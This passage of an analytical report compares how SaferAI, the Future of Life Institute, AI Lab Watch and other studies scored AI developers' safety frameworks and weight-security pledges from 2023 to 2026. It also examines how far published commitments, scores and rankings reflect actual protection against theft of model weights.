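xAI rose from 5% to 13% under the stricter wording. It had published a new framework in August 2025, which may explain the increase. Google DeepMind, whose framework also changed, stayed at 63%, and so did Meta at 38% and OpenAI at 5%. SaferAI did find that Google DeepMind had weakened its commitments elsewhere. The company had earlier written that it "will" update its case for a model's safety after further testing, and later only that it "may" do so if necessary. This lowered its score for monitoring whether its protections still work.

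SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. In February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring, Anthropic released a third version that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's 50% for being willing to halt development is therefore out of date, and its containment scores may be too, since they depend on the old text. SaferAI notes that Anthropic explained the change at length in public, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they weakened their commitments.

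### Why SaferAI rates the document

SaferAI gives three reasons for reading only the frameworks. The first is that a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a research paper or model card may describe something a company did once. For example, Anthropic described an open-ended search for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper. If the practice isn't in its framework, a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still follows it.

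SaferAI also considered fairness, because some companies publish far more than others and counting everything may reward large companies for their output. Its third reason is that model cards are hard to score consistently, since their depth varies a lot even between models from the same company, and it decided that rigour mattered more than scope.

The first reason is strong for most subjects but weaker for security. Judging whether a model is safe from thieves requires knowing how the company protects it now, and a model card may include more about that than a general policy. SaferAI gives no credit for a claim about present security that appears only in a model card, however detailed. The choice of which documents count can also be arbitrary. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but SaferAI scored the older one because it was more comprehensive.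 Any security commitment that appeared only in the new document would not have counted.

Reading one document per company reduces the advantage of publishing a lot but doesn't remove it. Amazon earned a high score for security partly because it wrote three pages on the subject. Stein-Perlman had the same problem with Google in 2024.

SaferAI acknowledges that it may underrate a company with good practices and thin documentation, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them. It also doesn't judge whether a company's commitments are any good. If a developer precisely defined weak security measures, only the criterion on proof would be likely to reveal the weakness. SaferAI argues that its criteria cover things companies ought to make public, so a low score probably means that the company's framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management.

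This reply is more convincing for some security criteria than for others. Companies can publish the level of protection they are aiming for without telling a thief anything useful, and Google DeepMind did so. They can also commit to an outside audit and say how they will choose the auditors. Secrecy is therefore a weak excuse for OpenAI's 5% on containment KCIs. Companies have better reasons to be vague about their security measures, so a low score on that criterion is weaker evidence of poor security.

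## Scoring public evidence that companies kept their security pledges

A company can write an excellent commitment and never carry it out. Two other groups of researchers compared what companies had published with what governments had asked of them, and both scored security separately.

### The 2023 review of company policies

Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to outline their policies in nine areas of AI safety. Six companies published their answers on 27 October, the same day the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of 42 practices in nine categories. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers with the list. The 15 scorers, who included Stein-Perlman, gave a company 2 points for each practice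 it met, 1 if it might have met it and 0 if it had not, for a maximum of 84. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

One of the nine categories was "Security controls including securing model weights". The group put the individual marks in a public spreadsheet, where readers can enter their own. In the article, they called Microsoft's controls excellent but wanted a stronger commitment to protecting weights, for example by requiring several people to authorise access. They described OpenAI's controls as "slightly less good than other labs". Amazon's answer was short but had a strong section on the physical security of its data centres.

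Meta lost points mainly on security and misuse prevention. The reviewers linked this to its support for open-weight models, which anyone can download. They quoted the government's guidance, which accepts that open access to low-risk models lets more people test them. But releasing the weights gives up many ways of preventing misuse. A developer that offers a model only through its own interface can monitor its use and can update or withdraw it. Meta's low mark probably reflects its decision to release weights more than its protection of unreleased models.

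The companies may not have seen the full list of 42 practices before they answered, since the government published it on the same day. Microsoft could have lost a mark for leaving out a control that nobody had asked it about. Anthropic lost points on data because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about user data, not training data. However, the government had asked about security as a topic, so a company that gave little detail could have written more.

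The overall ranking is now out of date. Most of the points Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost were for not yet having published a safety framework, which only Anthropic had done. According to METR, all six companies had one by December 2025.

### The White House pledge on model weights

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that sixteen companies kept their pledges. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The eight pledges ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to watermarking AI-generated images. The third was to protect proprietary, unreleased model weights, so Meta could publish a model and still keep the pledge as long as it guarded the weights until the release.

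The researchers divided the eight pledges into 30 indicators, each scored zero or one. Three concern model weights. The table leaves out Palantir, a software company that received all three points by default.

| Indicator | Words of the pledge | What earns the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for weights | "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Controls that protect the weights in particular; good general or cloud security is not enough | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
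| Insider threat detection | "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Limited access | "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | A restriction on access to the weights themselves; limits on access to data or code are not enough | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

None of the three indicators measures how strong the protection is. RAND's SL3 allows 20 people to copy the weights, but a company that let 2,000 people copy them could earn the point for limited access if they all needed the weights for their jobs. The three indicators make up a tenth of the overall score, and Meta scored 67% overall without earning a point on any of them.

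Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and safety frameworks. Then they used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done on each indicator since the start of 2023, and read the pages it linked to. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which the team calls substantial agreement, although two people guessing at random would agree on about half of such yes-or-no questions. The whole team discussed the other 117. The researchers also refined the criteria as they went, partly in response to their disagreements.

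### Which sentences earned a point

Anthropic earned two of the three points. For cybersecurity, the researchers relied on a 2023 post in which Anthropic described measures it was introducing specifically to protect model weights. These included two-party control, which prevents one person from acting alone, and standards for checking that nobody has tampered with the software it uses. The same measures would not have counted if Anthropic had described them as general good practice.

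Anthropic earned the point for insider threats because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme as part of the security standard for ASL-2 models. No other company published that much. The point shows only that Anthropic claimed to have a programme.

Anthropic did not earn the point for limited access because its framework described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that they restricted access to the model weights. It could probably have earned the point by adding a few words to that document, which it had already published. OpenAI earned the point by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can use sensitive resources, "including model weights".

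The researchers did not always apply this rule evenly. Cohere wrote that "access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools are limited to authorized employees" who need it for their role. The researchers denied Cohere the point because access to cloud infrastructure is not the same as access to weights. Google got the same point for limiting access to staff with a business need, although the published reason doesn't mention weights and the source appears to be a general page on how Google protects its production services. One such decision changes a company's score on this pledge by 33 percentage points.

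Plans were similarly difficult to score. Meta said it intended to introduce insider threat detection, but the researchers withheld the point because the company gave no evidence that it had. That standard is stricter than SaferAI's, which accepts planned measures. Yet the researchers gave Anthropic its cybersecurity point partly for measures it was still introducing.

Although the two studies have different dates, they relied partly on the same documents, so their agreement on Microsoft and Meta is weak confirmation. Microsoft earned its two points for the document it wrote for the British summit, which the 2023 reviewers had also praised. Meta lost its points because of its own answer to the British government. OpenAI went from slightly below the other labs in 2023 to joint first on this pledge, probably because it had published more about its security in 2024.

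### The scores, and how they compare with other pledges

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67% on weight security, and Amazon and Google scored 33%. All five had signed in the first round and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety. Meta, the Forum's only other member at the time, scored zero.

Wang and colleagues give two averages for the pledge, 17% and 22.9%, and the difference comes from Palantir's score. Their tables give Palantir 100%, or three points, because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. With those points, the sixteen companies earned 11 of 48, or 22.9%. The abstract reports 17% and eleven companies with zero, which is the result if Palantir gets no points. Leaving Palantir out makes more sense, since a company with no frontier model weights can neither keep nor break a promise to protect them. The other fifteen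 companies earned 8 of 45 points, or 18%, and ten of them scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

Weight security has the lowest average of the eight pledges, whichever of these counts is used. The table uses the study's own figures, including Palantir's default points.

| Pledge | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
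| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Watermarking scores so highly partly because companies whose models produce no sound or images received full marks by default. The eight companies whose models do produce sound or images averaged 84%, which would still put watermarking first.

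Some of the zeros for weight security are hard to interpret because the researchers scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI had released theirs (Llama 3.3, Nemotron-4 340B and Stable Diffusion 3.5) for download, so the pledge no longer covered those models. Scale AI scored zero with Donovan, a tool for military and intelligence planning, while Palantir, whose flagship was also a software platform, got full marks. Wang and colleagues doubt that it made sense to ask every company for the same promise, and recommend that governments tailor commitments to what each company does.

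### Whether a zero means a broken promise

The main objection to these scores is that a company may protect its weights well and not write about it. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept that a company could have kept its promises without leaving public evidence, and add that it might stay silent about its weight protection and insider programme for security reasons.

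The ten companies with no points account for 30 zeros, three each. According to the researchers' published reasons, they found no relevant evidence in 17 of these cases. In the other 13, they found something but judged it insufficient, as with Cohere's sentence on cloud access. Similarly, IBM and Nvidia sold security services to customers but did not clearly state that they used them to protect their own models. None of the 30 zeros was based on a finding that a company had left its weights unprotected.

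The researchers answer that it is fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the promises were public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Relying on companies' own publications also lets each company control its score. Because at least one company had earned each of the three points, the researchers conclude that others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

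This is a good reply to the claim that companies had to stay silent. A thief learns almost nothing from a sentence saying that a company has an insider threat programme, or that it restricts its weights to people who need them. The case is a little weaker for insider threats, where Anthropic is the only example. But even if all ten companies could safely have published such a sentence, a company's failure to publish one doesn't show that it lacked the controls. The zeros are good evidence that the public couldn't check the promise, but much weaker evidence that companies broke it.

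For some of the other pledges, a lack of public evidence is a stronger sign that a company didn't keep its word. A company that promises to report its model's limitations and publishes nothing has broken that promise. Rewards for reporting weaknesses also have to be public, or few outsiders would know to look for weaknesses. Eight companies scored zero on rewards, which Wang and colleagues found especially surprising because companies have strong reasons to advertise them. The lower score for weight security (23%, compared with 34% for rewards) therefore doesn't show that companies took weight security less seriously.

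Asking the companies directly might have filled some of the gaps. *MIT Technology Review* did this in 2024, a year after the first signatures, and six of the seven original signatories gave brief replies. Several companies have also published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments, but Wang and colleagues found these were often vague and came without proof. One statement they quote, "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", does little more than repeat the pledge.

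They recommend that governments specify in advance what would count as evidence that a company kept its pledges, and require companies to report regularly, perhaps starting six months after signing. They cite as a model an Anthropic page that lists the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. Under such a requirement, a company that published nothing about how it protects its model weights would at least have broken its promise to report.

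## How the developers ranked from 2024 to 2026

Wang and colleagues scored each company once, at the end of 2024. SaferAI, FLI and Stein-Perlman updated their ratings, so readers can compare the same developers at several dates. These ratings measure overall safety, and security is only part of that. Stein-Perlman gave security 12% of a company's total score, and SaferAI gives it about 6%. FLI's reviewers grade companies in six domains, with no separate indicator for security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), companies rarely disclose enough for outsiders to assess "cybersecurity investments to protect model weights". FLI's Safety Frameworks domain comes closest to covering security. FLI took the domain's four indicators from SaferAI, and one of them covers containment along with misuse safeguards and other protections.

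Some early results are available only as labels or letter grades. Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* gave numerical scores for only two of the six companies that SaferAI rated in October 2024, and TIME later added Meta's score of 14%. Meta got the only F in FLI's first index in December 2024 (Tom's Guide, *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*). SaferAI's 2026 results come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which SaferAI revised in 2026. FLI notes that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

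| Rating and date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | 2.2 out of 5 | "Weak" | "Weak" | 14% | 0 out of 5 | Mistral "very weak" |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 18% | |
| SaferAI, 2026 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% | G42 24%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% |
| FLI, December 2024 | 2.13 (C) | D+ | 1.55 (D+) | F | Above F | One more company, above F |
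| FLI, July 2025 | 2.64 (C+) | 2.10 (C) | 1.76 (C-) | 1.06 (D) | 1.23 (D) | Zhipu AI 0.62 (F), DeepSeek 0.37 (F) |
| FLI, December 2025 | 2.67 (C+) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.08 (C) | 1.10 (D) | 1.17 (D) | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) 1.12 (D), DeepSeek 1.02 (D), Alibaba Cloud 0.98 (D-) |
| FLI, July 2026 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.65 (F) | Z.ai 0.88 (D-), Alibaba Cloud 0.87 (D-), DeepSeek 0.47 (F), Mistral 0.33 (F) |
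| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% | Microsoft 3%, DeepSeek 1% |
| FLI Safety Frameworks only, July 2025 | C | C | D+ | D+ | D+ | Zhipu AI F, DeepSeek F |
| FLI Safety Frameworks only, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D+ | Z.ai D-, DeepSeek F, Alibaba Cloud F |
| FLI Safety Frameworks only, July 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | Z.ai D-, Alibaba Cloud D-, DeepSeek F, Mistral F |

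In December 2024 FLI's reviewers had given Anthropic a D+ for its safety framework and Google DeepMind a D-.

Stein-Perlman revised some category scores on AI Lab Watch between July 2025 and the site's last version, but the totals hardly changed. With the July weights, the final scores come to about 28% for Anthropic, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for OpenAI, assuming he left planning and information sharing unchanged.

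### The usual order and its exceptions

Anthropic comes first in all eight sets of overall results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the next two places, in varying order, in every edition of FLI's index, on AI Lab Watch and in SaferAI's first ratings. For example, Google DeepMind was ahead in SaferAI's 2024 ratings, and OpenAI overtook it in 2025.

Even the top-ranked developers received low or middling grades. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* called only grades above 4 out of 5 "strong", and it rated Anthropic's 2.2 "moderate". TIME reported that no company scored better than "weak" in July 2025. Anthropic's best overall grade from FLI is a C+.

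Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI on AI Lab Watch came mostly from research. Stein-Perlman gave DeepMind 56% for boosting safety research and OpenAI 37%, a difference worth 2.7 points in the total. He also gave DeepMind 26% for planning and OpenAI 0%. SaferAI, which ignores research papers, scores OpenAI 13 points higher than DeepMind. The two ratings are compatible because a company can publish excellent research and still commit itself to very little.

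The same difference helps explain the most surprising result, Meta's place above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues say that Meta made more explicit commitments on risk modelling and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's wording left the company more discretion. AI Lab Watch and FLI also consider research and model cards, and both put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

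In SaferAI's 2026 scores, Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point overall when the four dimensions are averaged. Meta is ahead by 27% to 21% on risk analysis, 15% to 11% on governance, and one point on risk identification. But Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20% on risk treatment, the dimension that includes most of the containment criteria. Reading the overall ranking as a security ranking would therefore put the two companies in the wrong order, at least by SaferAI's own standards.

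Amazon is an even clearer case. It ties for sixth place overall, well behind Anthropic and OpenAI, yet earned the most points for containment.

### How far SaferAI and FLI agreed in July 2025

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published new results on the same day in July 2025, and five developers were in both. FLI's scores below are from the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

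| Developer | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | FLI score | FLI rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 1 | 2.64 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.10 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 22% | 3 | 1.06 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 1.76 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 18% | 5 | 1.23 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement between two rankings as one number. It is 1 if the orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 6, and there are five developers, so the formula gives:

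1 - (6 × 6) / (5 × (5² - 1)) = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7

That looks like fairly strong agreement, but five cases can't support much. There are 120 possible ways to order five companies. If one rating had simply shuffled them, 14 of the 120 orders would have matched the other rating at least this well, which is a chance of about 12%. By the usual standards of statistics, that is too high to rule out luck. (The calculation is only a rough guide anyway, since neither organisation chose its companies at random.)

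Removing a single company can also change the correlation a great deal. Without Meta, the two ratings rank the other four companies in the same order, so the correlation is 1. Without Anthropic, it is 0.4. Among Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI alone, it is -0.5, so the agreement in the full list comes entirely from the top two companies. Meta scored only two percentage points higher than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's scale, and if they had swapped places, the correlation for the full list would have been 0.9.

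Both organisations put Anthropic and OpenAI above the other three developers and disagreed mainly about Meta. These five cases can't show that the two ratings measure the same thing, let alone that either measures security.

For the same five developers, AI Lab Watch's July 2025 ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with FLI's and 0.7 with SaferAI's. These correlations don't settle the matter, because comparing the same five companies again adds less evidence than three separate studies of different companies would.

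The ratings also share some material, so some agreement is to be expected. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, although its own reviewers decide the grades. It uses Stein-Perlman's tracking of safety research in another domain. In July 2025, FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C for their frameworks and the other three developers a D+, which fits SaferAI's order. But the evidence they received included SaferAI's scores, so this isn't independent confirmation.

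### Why a score can change when a company doesn't

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in SaferAI's ratings in July 2025 than in October 2024. Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5, equivalent to 44%, to 35%.

Part of the fall had to do with security. According to TIME, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its safety framework days before it released its Claude 4 models. The commitment was to tackle insider threats by the time it released models that capable. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, called this "very bad process". But this change can't easily explain the full nine-point fall. Containment is worth only 6.1 points under the 2025 method, and Anthropic still earned 2.3 of them in SaferAI's later scores. The change therefore lowered its containment score by about four points at most, and probably much less, and may have lowered its governance score a little.

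SaferAI acknowledged that some of the differences came from its more detailed method. It had also stopped counting research papers and model cards, which was especially likely to hurt Google DeepMind. Campos said the company scored low despite some good safety research because it made few solid commitments. Google DeepMind could therefore have fallen without doing anything differently. A company spokesperson objected that the reports left out some of its safety work, and SaferAI's did so by design.

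Campos also called Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". But that was a failure of practice, so it can't have lowered a score based only on safety frameworks. To find out how much of Google DeepMind's fall reflected a real change, SaferAI would have to score the company's 2024 framework by the 2025 criteria.

The new method did not lower every score. Meta's rose from 14% to 22%, and xAI's from 0% to 18%. xAI's score rose because the company had put more in writing. In October 2024, Campos said, it had published almost nothing about risk management, and by the following July it had a draft framework. The final version, published in August 2025, left out the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. xAI's score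 then fell to 16%.

A company's rank can fall even when its score stays the same. Google DeepMind scored 20% in both July 2025 and 2026 but fell from fourth place to fifth because SaferAI had started rating G42. FLI added Mistral in July 2026, but this didn't lower any other company's rank because Mistral came last. FLI chooses companies partly by how capable their models are, but it also wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when FLI chose the companies.

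FLI has changed its indicators too. It used 42 in December 2024, 33 in July 2025, 35 that December and 37 in July 2026. Anthropic's rise from 2.13 to 2.64 between the first two editions coincided with the largest of these changes, so it is weak evidence that the company improved. The two newest indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are in the Current Harms domain, so a company's grade there could change because of something it had been doing for years.

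The reviewers also changed. Two of the eight from December 2025 had left by July 2026 and one new member had joined, though FLI describes the panel as largely the same. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the averages for only the reviewers who took part both times. Even a slightly stricter newcomer could change a grade when a score is close to a boundary. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the cutoff.

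Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. Such a panel might well give lower grades than other experts would. If it were equally strict with every company, the ranking would stay the same, so the panel's possible strictness casts more doubt on the letter grades than on the ranking.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in July 2026, and its score increased from 1.10 to 1.32. It would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below 1.10. xAI's fall was much larger, from 1.17 to 0.65, and FLI found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. FLI sends companies a survey, which Meta answered in 2026 but not in December 2025, while xAI did the reverse. The survey fills gaps in the public record, particularly on whistleblowing, and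 answering it is itself one of FLI's indicators, so some of these changes may reflect which companies responded.

DeepSeek's scores are harder to explain. They went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then to 0.47 within a year, with an F for Safety Frameworks each time. In December 2025 FLI gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, which may have raised Chinese companies' scores, but it did the same for the next edition, when DeepSeek's score fell. FLI had also praised DeepSeek's employees for speaking more openly about the risks of advanced AI. It is unlikely that DeepSeek's safety practices improved and then worsened as much as its scores did.

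FLI's Safety Frameworks grades are probably its best results for tracking companies over time, because the domain kept the same four indicators from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+ to B- over that period. Yet in July 2026 the reviewers complained that Anthropic and others had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, and FLI quotes one comment that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI also credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, which might have outweighed the change to its pause promise. A company's grade can rise on unchanged indicators even when it has weakened a commitment that matters to a particular reader.

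### Developers that publish their weights

Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral have all released open-weight models, and each rating handles these companies differently.

AI Lab Watch did not cover Mistral. It judged Meta and DeepSeek by the same criteria as other developers, and both scored 0% for security and 0% for misuse prevention, a category that concerns models offered through a company's own interface. Nearly four of Meta's five overall points came from its 28% score for boosting safety research. The criteria for that category include giving outside researchers deep access to models, so releasing weights may have helped Meta's total.

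SaferAI gives Meta 21%, slightly above the median, but leaves out DeepSeek and Mistral because they have no safety framework. Mistral was one of the two companies labelled "very weak" in October 2024, and it disappeared from the ratings when the method changed.

Since SaferAI scores written commitments, an open-weight developer can earn full marks for containment by promising, for example, to keep any model that crosses a dangerous threshold on a secure server and not release it. The score would then cover only the company's plans for its most dangerous future models, not the models already available for download.

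The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades all three companies and gives an F for Safety Frameworks to those without a framework. In July 2025 it advised Meta to invest in "tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models", meaning protections that survive attempts to train them away. The December edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) went further and recommended more caution about releasing weights at all. One of FLI's indicators is whether a company prevents users from disabling safeguards by fine-tuning (training a finished model further). A company that keeps its weights private can refuse suspicious fine-tuning requests, but once it publishes them, it cannot control what people do with them on their own computers.

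Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts. It argued that open weights let businesses build in the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe. The complaint is reasonable for the fine-tuning indicator, but it doesn't explain the rest of Mistral's result. Mistral got an F in five of the six domains and a D- in the other, and most of the indicators don't depend on how a company distributes its models. A company that publishes weights can still protect whistleblowers, answer a survey and write a safety framework, which Mistral had promised to do and which earned Meta a C-. Even if FLI had given Mistral a C for Current Harms, the domain that includes the fine-tuning indicator, Mistral's overall score would have been at most 0.66, because each domain counts for a sixth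 of the total, and 0.66 is still an F.

A score for protection against theft has no clear meaning when a model's weights are already public. A score of 0% suggests that the company failed to guard something it chose to give away. Giving 100% because nobody can steal the weights would be absurd, since any attacker can already get them. Leaving the item out, as the White House pledge did by covering only unreleased weights, is more accurate but can make a risky release look neutral. Whether the release was a mistake depends on what the model can do, which a rater can judge better from tests for dangerous capabilities than from the company's security.

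An open-weight developer still has things to protect. It may test a model before release and decide that publishing it would be too dangerous, but that decision can't contain the model if someone has already copied the files. An intruder who secretly altered a model before release would also pass the change on to everyone who downloaded it. Both leaks that RAND cited happened at companies that also publish models, Meta and Mistral. A useful security score for such a company would cover its unreleased models and its ability to withhold a model, and would mark the published ones as not applicable.

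## Whether a higher score means better protection

SaferAI gives Anthropic 34% and Cohere 8%. Concluding from these scores that Anthropic's models are harder to steal requires three assumptions: that a score reflects what the company published, that the published text reflects the controls the company really has, and that those controls would stop the attackers who matter. Even if all three are roughly true, the conclusion can still be weak because their errors add up.

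Suppose the correlation at each step is 0.7, which most people would call strong, and each step depends only on the one before it. The correlation between a company's score and its protection is then:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

If scores and protection both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-scoring of two companies is also the better protected one is:

1/2 + arcsin(0.343) / π = 0.61

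Guessing would be right half the time. Nobody has measured the real correlations, so 61% is not an estimate for any actual rating.

### What a zero can mean

SaferAI's scores reflect what companies wrote fairly closely, so the assumption about published text mostly holds, but a low score is hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues gave both Naver and xAI 0% for containment measures. Naver's framework describes no such measures, while xAI claims in its framework that appropriate ones are in place but gives no details. Neither company said that its security was weak. A developer that wrote nothing about containment would also get 0%, whether it kept its weights on an isolated network or on a poorly guarded server.

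xAI arguably deserved 10% on SaferAI's scale for how it defined its measures, because it at least mentioned them. That would have added only about a quarter of a point to xAI's total. Still, the facts behind the two companies' zeros differ, and the scores alone don't show this.

The same problem affects leading developers. In the scores the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, OpenAI and xAI both got 5% for stating how secure their models must be, although OpenAI ranked second overall and xAI last of the five. Stein-Perlman nevertheless guessed that OpenAI's actual security was slightly above SL2.

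SaferAI doesn't score companies that publish no framework, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does, and it can give them different grades. In its July 2026 index, FLI gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for Safety Frameworks and DeepSeek and Mistral an F, although none of the four had published one. Reviewers had raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because both had dedicated safety teams. That may be a fair reason for a better grade, but having a safety team doesn't show who can copy a company's models.

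### Promises and undisclosed controls

Suppose one developer has let only 20 employees copy its model weights for the past year, but its framework doesn't mention the limit. Another lets 500 employees copy its weights, and its framework explains in detail how it will reduce the number to 20 once its models become dangerous enough. SaferAI's criterion for defining containment measures is worth up to 2.63 points. The second developer could earn 90% of that, or about 2.4 points, and the first would earn nothing, even though the second currently has far more employees whom a thief could try to bribe.

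Companies also break promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders noticed because model cards are supposed to be public. They would probably never find out if a company failed to introduce a promised limit on who can copy its weights. The known broken promises are therefore likely to be about things other than security, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how often companies break security promises.

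In its July 2026 index, FLI calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on a gap between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies do business and respond to new laws. That is a reason for general caution, but it is not evidence about security, since FLI says it can't assess how well companies protect their weights.

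SaferAI responds to the complaint about undisclosed controls by saying that companies ought to document them publicly. Stelling and colleagues accept that a detailed commitment can expose a company to legal liability, but they see this exposure as the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. These are good reasons to use the score as a judgement of a company's openness. A regulator who wants to hold companies to their commitments should give no credit for a control that nobody outside the company knows about. But the score is less useful to a customer who wants to know whether a model is likely to be stolen, because an undisclosed control protects the weights just as well as a published one.

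A rater could also treat silence as a sign of weakness, though this is more reasonable for some facts than for others. Good security attracts customers and pleases governments, so companies that have it will want to advertise it, and those that say nothing probably have little to advertise. This argument works best when publishing carries little risk and readers can check the claims. But security details can help an attacker, and nobody can verify a bare claim such as xAI's, so even a well-protected company may see little point in publishing either. The argument is stronger for facts that are safe to publish, such as the level of protection a company is aiming for, and silence about those is probably some evidence of weakness.

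Meta's framework shows how a company might reasonably limit what it discloses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta describes its threat scenarios but withholds the details of how someone could carry them out, citing the balance between transparency and security. SaferAI still gave Meta 75% for describing its required security levels in words. Meta could therefore keep its most sensitive details private and do well on that criterion. The most informative facts about a company's security are the gaps its staff have found but not yet closed, and no responsible company would publish those.

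Google DeepMind made a broader objection to SaferAI's and FLI's ratings in July 2025. A spokesperson told TIME that the company's approach to safety and security "extends well beyond what's captured", and that the reports left out some of its safety work and some industry benchmarks. This is plainly true of SaferAI's rating, which covers only the framework. It is less convincing against FLI, whose reviewers also considered research papers and news reports and whose staff invited companies to supply non-public information. The statement TIME printed didn't name any security control that either group had missed. Google may well have many, but without specifics readers can't judge how much higher the score should be.

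### What reported break-ins show

A control that is in place may still not stop the attackers it is meant for. SaferAI's method can't detect badly designed protections, because that would require internal documents and data on how the protections perform. Stelling and colleagues write that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, but they note that this assumes a framework's quality correlates with lower risk. Publicly reported incidents are one of the few ways for outsiders to check that assumption.

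In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's latest technologies. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* relays a New York Times report that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) says the hacker took details of how OpenAI's technologies were designed. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and didn't tell law enforcement because they didn't believe a foreign government was involved.

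The public learned of the break-in only in July 2024. In the meantime, the Cambridge group had scored OpenAI's policies at 74%, and Stein-Perlman had launched AI Lab Watch with a security category. Neither could have taken the break-in into account unless someone inside OpenAI had told them. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI at the end of 2024, after the break-in became public, but their rules excluded press reports. OpenAI tied for first on protecting its weights.

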